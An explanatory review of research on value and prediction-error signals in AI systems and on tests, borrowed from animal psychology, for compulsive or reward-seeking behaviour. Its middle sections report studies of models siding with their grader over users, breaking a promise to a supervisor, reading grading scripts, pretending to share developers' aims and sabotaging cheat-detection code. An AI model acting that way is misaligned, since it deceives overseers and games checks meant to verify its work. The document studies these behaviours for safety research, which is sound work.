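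The probe was a small separate network that read one layer of the language model and output a value. Training minimised the TD errors between successive tokens, with a final reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The language model's own weights stayed fixed.

The team then removed the probe's inputs, starting with the neurons to which it gave the least weight. The probe was almost as accurate when it used fewer than 1 per cent of the neurons, which the team named value neurons. Its predictions were only moderately good, though. Using only the value neurons, before the model had written anything, the probe ranked a problem the model would solve above one it wouldn't 67 per cent of the time, averaged over four small models and two tests. Chance is 50 per cent, and ranking by question length alone gave 62 per cent. On finished answers to another set of problems, the figure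 was mostly above 80 per cent.

To find out whether the model uses these neurons, Xu and colleagues silenced them in a version of Qwen-2.5-7B trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. They set 1 per cent of the neurons in a single layer to zero, and repeated this for each of four early layers:

| Neurons silenced | Average accuracy on MATH-500 |
|---|---|
| None | 75.2% |
| Value neurons | 20.3% |
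| Random neurons | 74.6% |
| Neurons chosen by a probe for the next token | 76.4% |
| Neurons with the largest weights | 71.6% |
| Neurons chosen by Wanda, a standard measure of importance | 65.8% |

The damage varied greatly between layers. Silencing value neurons in layer 2 reduced accuracy to 37.0 per cent, while silencing those in layer 5 reduced it to 1.2 per cent. Silencing the layer 2 neurons also lowered accuracy on two other reasoning tests, by 40 and 16 percentage points, but changed accuracy on two factual recall tests by less than 4 points.

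The controls show that these neurons matter much more than most, but not that they matter because they carry value. Some neurons are important to a network for general reasons, such as unusually strong activity. In layer 3, silencing the neurons selected using Wanda cut accuracy to 48.2 per cent, though Wanda has nothing to do with reward. The comparison with factual recall helps less than it seems, because a damaged network has many more chances to go wrong in a long chain of reasoning than in a short factual answer. A collapse in accuracy is also an odd result of losing a value signal, since someone who misjudges their chances of solving a problem can usually still do the arithmetic.

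Xu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary. They say that a probe trained on different answers might select different neurons, and that the selected neurons may overlap with those that have very large activity. They haven't tested models with more than 32 billion parameters, and they use the biological names only as an analogy.

Most of the signal probably does not come from reinforcement learning. The team ran the same search on the original Qwen-2.5-7B, before any training on rewards. Of the neurons selected in either the original or a reward-trained version, 28 to 29 per cent were selected in both, compared with 0.5 per cent expected by chance. Even a model trained only to predict text could benefit from representing whether a line of reasoning is going well, since that affects what comes next.

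### "Dopamine neurons"

The same team looked for neurons that track changes in value. They split each answer into paragraphs and had the model complete the answer many times from the end of each paragraph. The share of correct completions gave the value at that point. If 3 in 10 completions succeed before a paragraph and 8 in 10 after it, the paragraph has a prediction error (δ) of about +0.5. A second probe learned to predict these errors from the model's activity, again using only a small fraction of the neurons, which the team called dopamine neurons.

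One of them, number 1,517 in layer 5, peaked when the model found a key step and dipped when it made a mistake. But these are selected examples, and the overall fit was weak. In the 7B model, the rank correlation between predicted and measured errors averaged 0.28 across layers, where 1 would be a perfect match. The team calculated this using only paragraphs that changed the chance of success by more than 0.3.

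The signal still had a practical use. When the probe chose each next paragraph from four candidates, three models solved an average of 72.3 per cent of the problems, compared with 66.1 per cent when the choice was random and 67.3 per cent when the models judged the candidates themselves. These results use the layer where the probe worked best, which may slightly overstate its benefit.

### Errors that arise within a prompt

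Xu's probes measured progress on a single problem. In *Sparse Autoencoders Reveal Temporal Difference Learning in Large Language Models*, Demircan, Saanum and colleagues (2024) studied a setting closer to ordinary reward learning, where a model had to learn by trial and error which choices earned rewards. In their main task, Llama 3 70B went left or right to reach one of two states, then chose again to receive a reward. The model played 30 rounds, with all earlier choices and rewards in its prompt. Its weights stayed fixed, so any improvement came from in-context learning.

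Llama 3 70B often found the best policy, while the 8B model did no better than chance. A Q-learning model fit the 70B model's choices better than a variant that used only the next reward, which suggests that Llama's first choice depended on where it would lead.

The team then used sparse autoencoders, networks that re-express a model's activity as a combination of a few active features, each ideally with a single meaning. The feature that best matched δ, the error in the Q-learning model, was in layer 34. Its correlation with δ was 0.58, so the two shared about a third of their variance (0.58² = 0.34). The feature's activity jumped when the team changed the rewards or the effects of the choices halfway through a game.

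Switching off this feature made Llama play significantly worse and less like a Q-learner. Switching off the same layer's feature least related to δ did not make its choices less like a Q-learner's. In a second task, Llama predicted the moves of Q-learning agents in a small grid. Switching off four features with correlations of at least 0.75 affected its predictions, while switching off unrelated features in the same layers made little difference.

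Similar signals appeared without any reward. Llama read a sequence of 401 arbitrary names, generated by a random walk through a hidden network of 15 points, and learned to predict which name could come next. Some of its features tracked TD errors about future positions, so a TD-like signal in a language model need not concern value. Costa and colleagues similarly found that dopamine in rats responds to errors about neutral cues.

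### Why a readable error need not teach anything

A probe can find an error signal that the network does not use. Similarly, Lee and colleagues found an activity pattern that predicted language models' bets without affecting them. A probe may also respond to something that only accompanies an error, such as the phrases a model writes when it detects a mistake.

Even a signal that affects the answer may play no part in training. Under the group-relative method, the training program calculates each answer's advantage from the grader's scores alone. If a fault doubled neuron 1,517's activation, the model might write something different, but the advantage of any given answer would stay the same. In Steinberg's experiment, by contrast, an artificial dopamine burst changed what the rats learned.

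Demircan's experiment comes closer to Steinberg's because the signal could affect learning within the prompt. But the team switched the feature off just before Llama chose, so the change may have disrupted the choice rather than what Llama had learned from earlier rewards. Neuroscientists face the same ambiguity with the dopamine burst at a cue, which may help produce a response as well as train it. A cleaner test would alter the feature only while the model reads the result of one choice, then measure its later choices. Any learning this test found would still last only as long as the prompt.

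### Testing whether a model pursues its grader's approval

Training could also make reward itself a goal. A model that writes good code because users want it behaves identically to one that does so because the grader rewards it, as long as the grader rewards what users want. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) separated these motives by changing what a model believes about its grader. It defines reward-seeking as how much such beliefs change the model's behaviour, so a model can earn high rewards without being a reward-seeker.

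The team, from the safety organisation Apollo Research and OpenAI, trained two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles. In one copy's documents, the grader preferred one style of Python code and users preferred another. The other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The documents described only these preferences, not how AI models behaved, so the copies had no examples to imitate. If each copy wrote code in the style its documents attributed to the grader, the model was following the grader's preference over the users'.

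Naming only the grader's preference did not work in early trials. A model trained to please OpenAI's leadership read that European law required a certain style, inferred that the leadership must support the law, and adopted the style. Stating the preferences in the prompt would have been simpler, but capable models often recognise such a prompt as a test. The team checked the final method on three models they had trained to please the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. It correctly identified whom each model was trained to please every time on short Python tasks.

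They then applied it to saved versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that aimed at capability and included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later versions sided more with the grader against users, OpenAI's leadership and a fictional European law. The versions differed much less when the documents set two of these other authorities against each other, so the trend was not just a growing tendency to obey whatever the documents said.

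In the most worrying test, the model had to break a promise to a supervisor to complete a coding task. In the documents, OpenAI's leadership had the opposite preference to the grader's.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise if the grader rewards completing the task | Broke it if the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

When the grader supposedly rewarded completion, the odds of breaking the promise were about twice as high in the early version and about 68 times as high in the late version. But the late version had broken the promise about as often before it saw any documents, so the documents did not cause its 87 per cent rate of dishonesty. The experiment showed how easily the same model became honest once it believed that honesty would be rewarded. The choice was often explicit in the late version's reasoning.

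Models trained to cheat on tests were even more sensitive to the grader's preference. In gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, the average shift towards that preference rose from 33 percentage points before this training to 86 after it.

### How far the result extends

The method does not show why a model wants the grader's approval. A model might value approval for its own sake or seek it for the sake of another goal, such as avoiding modification, and Højmark and colleagues' definition covers both. Their results apply only to the kinds of task tested, and the strength of the trend varied between tests. The documents may have favoured one authority in some way the team overlooked, and in some settings the models rarely recalled what they had learned from the documents.

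The only published attempt to reproduce the rise in reward-seeking in another family of models failed. The blog post *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) compared versions of the open model Olmo 3 from before and after reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, and found no such rise. Olmo 3 may have had too little of this training, or o3's training may have contained something unusual. Until someone repeats the experiment on more models, the evidence for the rise comes from only one training run.

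Other signs suggest that models represent their graders. Højmark and colleagues cite Anthropic's report on Claude Fable 5, in which the model's activity differed between tasks that were easier and harder to cheat on. This difference grew during training, and steering the model away from its representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its training reward. Because steering had an effect, this is better evidence than a probe alone. But a representation of the grader is not a value estimate, and following many ordinary instructions requires some idea of how the work will be judged.

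### Why varied training might favour reward-seeking

*Physics of RL* uses a toy model to argue that more varied training makes reward-seeking more likely, even if it is very rare at first. This is because working out what the grader wants helps in nearly every task, unlike habits that suit one task and are useless in most others.

A simple calculation shows the idea. Suppose a habit specific to one task starts with odds of 1 in 100 and reward-seeking with odds of 1 in a million, both relative to answers that use neither. Each rewarded update multiplies a strategy's odds by 1.02. With 1,000 updates on a single task, both strategies gain by the same factor, so the specific habit stays 10,000 times as common. If the updates cover 100 tasks, each specific habit gets only 10 of them and its odds rise to just 0.012. Reward-seeking benefits from all 1,000, and its odds rise to about 400. (This assumes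 that what the model learns about seeking reward on one task carries over fully to the others.)

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, formalises such arguments in a framework called trait selection decomposition, which measures the separate training pressures that make a trait more or less common. The team has checked the framework against several training set-ups. It predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, varied training favours strategies that work across tasks. This is consistent with the rise in o3, but the rise could have other explanations, such as the model becoming better at reasoning about its situation.

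Honest effort also works across tasks, so training on varied tasks does not favour reward-seeking alone. Reward-seeking has an advantage over honest effort only where the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* adds that reward-seeking is one of several motives that training could favour equally, and that it is far from certain that any of them will arise.

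### From cheating on tests to wider misbehaviour

In November 2025, Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported an experiment in which the grader rewarded cheating. They gave a pretrained model information about ways to cheat on programming tests, then trained it on coding tasks from Anthropic's own training that were open to such cheats. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to misbehave in ways that the training had never rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users and pretending to share its developers' aims. When the researchers asked it to work on code for detecting this kind of cheating, it tried to sabotage the code 12 per cent of the time.

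The researchers made cheating more likely than usual by choosing exploitable tasks and telling the model about the cheats. The result therefore shows what can follow from cheating, but not how often it does. Ordinary safety training on chat-style questions made the model behave well in similar chats, but the model still misbehaved when working as an agent.

This is runaway value acquisition in the sense that the behaviour spread to situations where nothing had reinforced it. But the size of the rewards does not explain how far it spread. When the training prompts described cheating as acceptable, the model still learned to cheat, and the cheats earned the same scores, but it mostly did not develop the wider misbehaviour. The spread apparently depended on what cheating implied about the model's character, which the model could infer from the many human texts that connect cheating with other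 wrongdoing. Højmark and colleagues note that this remedy, called inoculation prompting, can still leave some undesirable generalisation.

### An accurate error about a flawed reward

In all these cases, the training signal can reflect the score accurately. If two of eight answers pass by tampering with the tests, they get the same advantage as two correct answers would. The program correctly compares each score with the average, but the grader has wrongly given full marks to cheating. In Redish's model, the fault is instead in the prediction error, δ.

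The error can also be compensated, because the advantage disappears once every answer gets full marks. But developers may keep adding harder tasks, which gives reward-seeking new opportunities to grow.

Some versions of o3 opened the scripts that would grade their work. Reading the script can raise the score, so excessive wanting isn't needed to explain the behaviour. It looks only a little like sign-tracking, in which a rat gnaws a lever that signals food even though gnawing doesn't produce the food.

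The two kinds of fault also respond differently to correction. Correcting the reward would not help Redish's agent, because every dose would still cause the surge. Correcting a grader should reduce cheating, since cheating would no longer earn a high score. But a reward-seeker could change its behaviour to satisfy the corrected grader. It would then look just like a model that shares its developers' aims, and it would earn no less reward in further training.

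Xu's probes don't show whether the value neurons represent the chance of being right or the chance of being marked right. The probes learned from mathematics problems with known answers, where the grader's score matches real success. Distinguishing the two would require tasks on which a wrong answer earns full marks.

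## Tests and warning signs for AI systems

An agent that keeps choosing a bad option may have a faulty prediction error, an accurate estimate of a flawed reward, or a habit that no longer depends on any estimate. Its choices can look the same in all three cases. Psychologists faced the same problem with rats and made progress by changing one thing, such as the value of the food, and watching what the rat did next. Eight tests of this kind can work on AI systems. Researchers have already run most of them in some form, though usually on small agents and often for other purposes.

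### Errors and value estimates

This test is based on a laboratory test that measures the dopamine response to a fully expected reward. That response should disappear with training unless learning cannot cancel the prediction error. For an AI system, the researcher picks situations that the agent has met many times, records the prediction error δ at each visit and averages the results. In a healthy learner, the average settles at zero even when outcomes are random. The warning sign is an average that stays positive while the estimated value V rises above what the situation actually returns.

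A small average error takes many visits to detect. The surge in Redish's simulations was 0.025. If individual errors have a standard deviation of 1, an average error of that size is two standard errors above zero only after (2/0.025)² = 6,400 visits.

Unfinished learning is the main cause of false alarms, because V lags behind whenever the agent is still improving. A target that rises with the estimate, as in the two-state example of runaway values, also produces lasting positive errors, but these disappear if the researcher holds the next state's value fixed. Using this test to check for non-compensable errors is still a proposal. It cannot work on group-relative advantages, because they average zero in every group by construction.

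Nobody can read an animal's V directly, but Eldar and Niv came close when they had people choose between slot machines that had paid equally often. An AI critic's V can be read directly, so a researcher can freeze the agent, record V in a sample of situations, let the agent continue from each one many times, and subtract the average discounted return from V. Van Hasselt and colleagues' Atari agent overestimated in every game, so some gap is normal. A gap that keeps growing, or that is much larger for one favoured action than for its alternatives, is a warning. The test can give a false alarm if the measured return leaves out a bonus that the critic learned to predict, or comes from an older policy. It also misses flawed rewards, because the critic of an agent sitting on Prasad's drug tile could be perfectly accurate.

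Measuring the value estimates inside a language model without a critic requires a probe, such as the one Xu and colleagues used to find value neurons. They scored the probe by how well it ranked problems, but adding 0.1 to every estimate would not change the ranking. A test for overvaluation would have to check whether about 70 per cent of the answers valued at 0.7 are correct. If fewer are, the error might be in the probe rather than the model.

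### Blocking with a suspected reward

In a blocking test, the agent first learns that cue A signals the suspected reward, until its prediction error is close to zero. Cue B then appears together with A, followed by the same reward. In a control copy of the agent, B appears with a cue that has never signalled anything, followed by the same reward. The tester then presents B alone, with learning switched off, to measure its value. If the prediction error works normally, B should have much less value in the first copy than in the control. The warning sign is that B gains about as much value in both copies, even though the same agent shows normal blocking with an ordinary reward of equal size. Normal blocking with the suspected reward does not rule out a problem, because rats showed blocking with cocaine and a small surge in the error would be easy to miss.

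Blocking can also fail because B is more noticeable than A. *PALMS* (2026), a program that simulates theories of associative learning, includes a design that makes the control cue as noticeable as the blocked one.

Something close to blocking occurs in ordinary agents. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained PPO agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a maze, then trained them on a second object. They measured what the agents valued by putting two objects in new mazes and recording which one the agent reached first. When the two training objects shared a feature, such as a cross shape, the agents valued the second object's new feature much less than when the objects shared nothing. A drug-like reward would stand out against this baseline, but the experiment did not include such a reward.

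Tests of learning within a prompt need a different baseline. Qiao (2025), in *Attention as Conditioning*, ran conditioning experiments on very small attention models trained to remember pairs of items. DeltaNet, whose memory update matches the Rescorla–Wagner rule exactly, showed clear blocking, with an index of 0.259, where 0 means no blocking. Softmax attention, the standard kind in language models, scored 0.006. It keeps every earlier token instead of correcting a shared prediction, so it has no error to cancel. A chatbot that shows no blocking during a conversation may therefore be working normally.

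### Revaluation

The classic test for habit is to train a rat to press a lever for food, make the food worthless to it somewhere else, and then return it to the lever without food. A rat that was pressing for the food presses less, while one that was pressing out of habit continues. Schulz and Scheuber (2026), in *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?*, describe a human version in which patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder kept responding for worthless outcomes more often than healthy people did. Schulz and Scheuber also cite five failed attempts to produce habits in healthy people through long training, although textbooks say that long training produces them.

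In a hypothetical example, four agents have learned to press a button that opens a room containing a reward of 1. An alternative gives a reward of 0.6.

1. The experimenter cuts the room's reward to 0 and puts each agent directly into the room 20 times, so that it can learn about the room without pressing the button.
2. The experimenter switches learning off and offers the choice.
3. Learning resumes for 96 more choices.

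The first agent is a planner that calculates the value of pressing from the value of the room. The second stores a separate value for pressing. The third does too, but the room also gives it a surge of 0.025 with Redish's floor, which the experimenter cannot remove. The fourth stores no values and learns from group-relative advantages in groups of eight choices. It presses 99.9 per cent of the time. The first three have a learning rate of 0.2, do not discount, and choose the option with the higher value.

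| Agent | Value of the room after step 1 | Choice in step 2 | Choices in step 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | 0.01 | Alternative | Alternative every time |
| Stored value | 0.01 | Button | Changes after 3 presses |
| Stored value with surge | 1.10 | Button | Button every time; value of pressing passes 1.5 |
| Policy only | None stored | Button | 91% chance of never trying the alternative |

Pressing the button in step 2 is a warning that the agent's pursuit no longer depends on what the outcome is worth. Step 3 shows whether experience corrects this. The last two agents usually keep pressing, but for different reasons. In one, the surge makes every prediction error positive. In the other, all eight choices in a group score 0, so every advantage is zero. Forcing both agents to try the alternative would tell them apart. For the agent without the surge, a single success in the group would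 have an advantage of +2.65 and start to correct the policy, but the agent with the surge would still value the button more.

Reinforcement learning has an established test of this kind, called LoCA. In *The LoCA Regret* (2020), an agent learns a task with two goals, worth 4 and 2. The first goal's reward then drops to 1, and the agent experiences the change only from inside a small zone near that goal, which it cannot leave. Afterwards, it should head for the other goal from anywhere outside that zone. *Towards Evaluating Adaptivity of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Methods* (2022) measures how far the agent falls short. A score of zero means that it adapts at once, but the paper cautions that even an adaptive agent may not score zero in a random environment. *Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) notes that LoCA also cannot assess an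 agent that never mastered the first task, and adds versions with noisy rewards and changing surroundings.

For language models, Schulz and Scheuber propose training one copy of an agent briefly and an identical copy at length, then making the outcome they were trained to earn worthless, with or without telling them. If the fault is excess habit, only the copy with long training should keep responding, but if the fault is weak planning, both should keep responding and both should be worse at identifying which response earns which outcome. They have not run this experiment.

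The closest experiments change the goal instead of the reward. In *Diagnosing Task Insensitivity in Language Agents*, Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026) replaced the user's task with "xxxx" partway through and told five models that they could ask for clarification. GPT-5.6-Sol acted anyway in 81 per cent of responses in a simulated household, 37 per cent in a science laboratory and 95 per cent in an online shop. In the household, the figure was 99.7 per cent when earlier steps suggested what to do next and 28.9 per cent when they left the choice open. Continuing could be a sensible guess at what the user wanted, so the team also gave models a new task that made the old task's next action wrong. In most settings, smaller models took that action more often as fine-tuning went on. One model correctly restated that two phones belonged in a safe, then put the phone it was holding in a drawer.

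*EVOKE* (2026) used 812 pairs of goals that required different actions in the same situation. The starting model chose correctly under both goals in 19.5 per cent of pairs, and more than half of its errors were actions that suited the other goal. Training that included alternative goals reduced such errors to 6.4 per cent of decisions. These results resemble habit, but in much of this training the model imitated recorded actions, so it may have had no learned value to revise.

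Revaluation tests give false alarms mainly when the outcome never motivated the behaviour. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) gave seven language models pairs of prompts that differed only in what would follow from good work, such as saving lives in one country or another. Blind comparisons of the results showed that the models did not work better for outcomes they said they preferred. Removing such an outcome would not change behaviour even in a healthy model, so researchers should first show that a more valuable outcome increases effort. Some persistence is also normal. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026) reports that people stick with a goal long after it stops being the best one, and that Qwen3 32B and Gemini 2.5 Pro do so to a similar degree.

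Sensitivity to revaluation can be worrying. When Højmark and colleagues changed what o3 believed its grader rewarded, the late version's behaviour changed dramatically. That rules out a fixed habit, but the model was tracking the wrong outcome.

### Breaking the link between action and reward

An animal that acts to get a reward should stop acting if the reward comes regardless. In a yoked design, one animal controls the outcomes and a second receives the same outcomes whatever it does. Martin Seligman and Steven Maier used this design with dogs and electric shocks in 1967. Dogs that could end the shocks later learned to escape shocks in a new box, but most of their yoked partners did not.

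Schulz (2026), in *Prior Action Control Causally Alters Language-Model Plasticity*, repeated the design with identical copies of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, that had already learned to answer "B, then A" in a two-turn game. One copy in each pair earned a reward 90 per cent of the time for that answer and 10 per cent of the time for any other. Its twin, the yoked copy, received the same rewards whatever it answered. Starting with B carried a penalty of 0.2. The copies with control over their rewards gave the old answer in 4,039 of 4,096 games, while the yoked copies gave it in 634. The yoked copies had mostly stopped accepting the penalty for an answer that no longer affected their rewards, which is the healthy result, whereas continuing to accept it would have been a warning sign.

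Without the cost, keeping the old answer would not be a sign of a problem, because all answers would earn the same on average. Random rewards can even strengthen an existing habit.

Schulz then trained both twins on a new task. The copies that had been in control learned it faster in all eight pairs. Copies that had received no rewards learned about as fast as the yoked ones, so the difference came mostly from a benefit of control rather than from helplessness in the yoked copies. In a second experiment, both twins trained on identical answers with the same number of rewards, and differed only in which answers were rewarded. The advantage appeared in all 16 pairs. Two models can therefore need different amounts of retraining for reasons that their current answers do not show, which matters for any test that measures how fast a bad habit disappears.

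### Raising the price

Experimenters can make a reward harder for a rat to get by requiring more lever presses. For an artificial agent, they can train copies with different penalties for the favoured action and plot how often each copy takes it. It is a warning sign if the agent grows less sensitive to the penalty with experience while the reward stays the same, as Redish's model predicts for drugs. Weak sensitivity alone is not a warning sign, because a large reward can justify a large penalty.

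The penalty for pressing must also be large enough to change the best policy. In the puzzle with the relief button, agents recovered when the penalty was 0.1 per press. Metoyer calculated that in a smaller version, the best policy gives up the button only when the penalty is above 0.0114, so some pressing at 0.01 is not a sign of compulsion. A poorly chosen measure can also cause a false alarm. Metoyer had labelled any agent that pressed more than five times per episode a "looper", and all 80 agents with no penalty met that definition. But an agent acting at random would press about 91 times in a full-length episode. Counting presses per step avoids this mistake.

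Metoyer's experiment compared different prices but did not measure whether sensitivity to price fell with experience. A test that measures this is still only a proposal. In a deployed language model, an experimenter could state the price in the prompt, but the result would then depend on how the model interprets the instruction.

### Removing the suspected reward

This test adapts extinction, the laboratory procedure of withholding a learned reward. The researcher continues training one copy of the AI system without the suspected reward and another with it, and measures how quickly the first comes to behave like an agent that never had the reward. In Prasad's agents, drug-seeking disappeared but avoidance mostly persisted. It is a warning sign if the system recovers much more slowly than it does after losing an ordinary reward of the same size.

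Recovery may also be slow for other reasons. The agent may never revisit the situation, or every advantage may be zero, as in the revaluation example. Many agents also keep learning from stored experience. In *Alignment by Socialization* (2026), simulated learners first learned conduct from people and then entered an environment that rewarded only task completion. One network that kept replaying all its old experience almost always followed the earlier conduct. A removal test should therefore clear the old rewards from the agent's stored experience. Ordinary values persist too. Brown and Young's agents kept valuing features of the first object after training on the second.

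Fast recovery can also be misleading, because a habit that seems gone may only be hidden. *Fine Until Fine-Tuned Further* (2026) notes that abilities that seem lost after fine-tuning are often still there. In its experiments, mathematical ability returned after training on the format of answers alone. Researchers can check for a hidden habit by briefly restoring the reward and timing the relapse. They also need to test a copy that never had the reward, because healthy agents can change quickly too. When Prasad introduced each modification to a healthy trained agent, all seven disorders began to appear within a quarter of the original training time.

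### Tracking a habit outside its setting

An animal may respond to a cue in a place where it never learned to, and a response that has disappeared can return when the animal goes back to the original place, an effect called renewal. To look for both in a language model, a researcher can fix a set of prompts that includes the rewarded setting and several others, then measure how often the habit appears at regular points in training. The researcher also trains a control copy without the suspected reward. The warning sign is that the habit becomes more frequent in the other settings, with no matching increase in the control copy.

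The main cause of false alarms is a different reward that favours the habit everywhere. OpenAI could not rule this out for the goblins without such a copy. Changes in what users ask could also cause a false alarm in live traffic, but not in tests with fixed prompts. Detecting rare habits also requires large samples. Finding ten examples of a word that appears in one answer in 10,000 takes about 100,000 answers.

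After developers remove a habit from a model, they should test the model again in the setting where it learned the habit. In Qiao's small models with softmax attention, an association that had faded in one context returned strongly in the context where the model first learned it, because the old tokens were still available. That result concerns memory within a prompt, so it does not show that trained habits will return in the same way.

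### Doses, matched controls and advance predictions

In a dose-response test, researchers train copies of a system with several strengths of the suspected cause, including zero, and repeat each with different random seeds. If the behaviour increases with the dose, it is unlikely to be an accident of one setting. But this pattern cannot show which fault is responsible, because a larger drug bonus and a larger non-compensable surge could both produce it. The test can also miss an effect if the measured behaviour is already at its limit without the suspected cause. For example, Prasad's simulated anxiety had no visible effect in a three-dimensional world because healthy agents already took the safe route every time.

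A matched control keeps the size and frequency of a reward or penalty but breaks its connection with the agent's situation, as Prasad's shuffled threat scores did. Agents stayed an average distance of 6.6 from the threat with the real penalty and 3.0 to 3.5 with the altered penalties. Schulz's second experiment was stricter because it also kept the answers identical. A test for a non-compensable error needs a different control, an agent that receives the same surge without the floor, so that learning can cancel the surge.

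Fixing measures and predictions before an experiment stops researchers from choosing whichever behaviour looks most like a disorder. Prasad chose one main measure for each disorder before running the experiments. Metoyer went further, recording predictions and scoring rules in files and publishing digital fingerprints of the files from later rounds. Nine of Metoyer's 23 hypotheses failed. For instance, a formula predicted that at most two of ten agents would repeatedly handle the key after the discount factor was lowered, but seven did. Readers can check that a file matches its fingerprint, but they have to trust Metoyer about when it was made.

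### Access and results so far

An outsider with ordinary access to a deployed model can detect persistence and spread, but most tests of their causes need training access.

| Test | Access needed | Use on AI systems |
|---|---|---|
| Lasting positive errors | Training logs, with a critic | Proposal |
| Value against returns | Critic's output, or internal activations for a probe | Atari agents; only ranking in language models |
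| Blocking | Training; behaviour only for learning within a prompt | Maze agents and small attention models, without a suspect reward |
| Revaluation | Training; behaviour only if the prompt announces the change | Game-playing agents; related tests in language models |
| Breaking the action–reward link | Training | Small language models |
| Rising price | Training; behaviour only for prices in a prompt | Puzzle agents |
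| Removing the reward | Training | Grid-world agents |
| Spread outside the setting | Behaviour; training to find the cause | GPT models and small language models |

Prompt-based tests are easy to run, but capable models may recognise them as tests. Højmark and colleagues report that GPT-5.5 treated a conflict between its grader and its users as a test and sided with the users. Their fine-tuning method avoids this problem but requires access to the model's weights.

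### Reading a positive result

Research on learned helplessness shows that behaviour alone may not reveal what an animal has learned. For decades, psychologists thought that animals given shocks they couldn't end became passive because they had learned that their actions were useless. A rival theory held that passivity is the normal response to prolonged shock, and that animals able to end the shocks had learned to overcome it. Both theories predicted the same behaviour in every shock experiment. Amat and colleagues tested between the theories by silencing part of the prefrontal cortex in rats while the rats were ending shocks themselves. The rats still learned to end the shocks, but a day later they were as passive as rats that had never had control. This supported the rival theory, which Maier and Seligman then adopted.

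The equivalent step for an AI system is to change the suspected error and leave the reward alone. Before that, a researcher should rule out a flawed reward by checking that the best policy would stop the behavior. If it would, the agent's error may be biased, but the agent may also be exploring too little or relying on an outdated stored value. A non-compensable error is the best explanation only if the logged error stays positive after the other causes are excluded and the value settles when the surge is removed. Silencing a value neuron would not be enough to show this, because it can damage the model's reasoning in general.

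A language model may also behave like an addict, a gambler or an anxious person because its training text describes how such people behave. Schulz and Scheuber suggest asking models from other developers to predict the result in advance. They tried this on an experiment in which GPT-4's anxiety score rose after it read about traumatic events and fell after relaxation exercises. Three other models predicted both changes for a human reader, so the result could reflect either an anxiety-like state or a plausible continuation of the text.

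For behaviour that comes from training, they recommend a "told copy", an untrained copy that reads about the training history in its prompt. If the copy behaves the same way, the description was enough to produce the result. If it doesn't, but it can use such descriptions on another task, the training added something. Schulz and Scheuber reviewed 43 studies, including Schulz's own, that described machines in psychiatric terms or induced comparable states in them. No study of a model trained on text had used either check. Only three had tested a psychiatric theory against its rivals, and none of the tests was conclusive.
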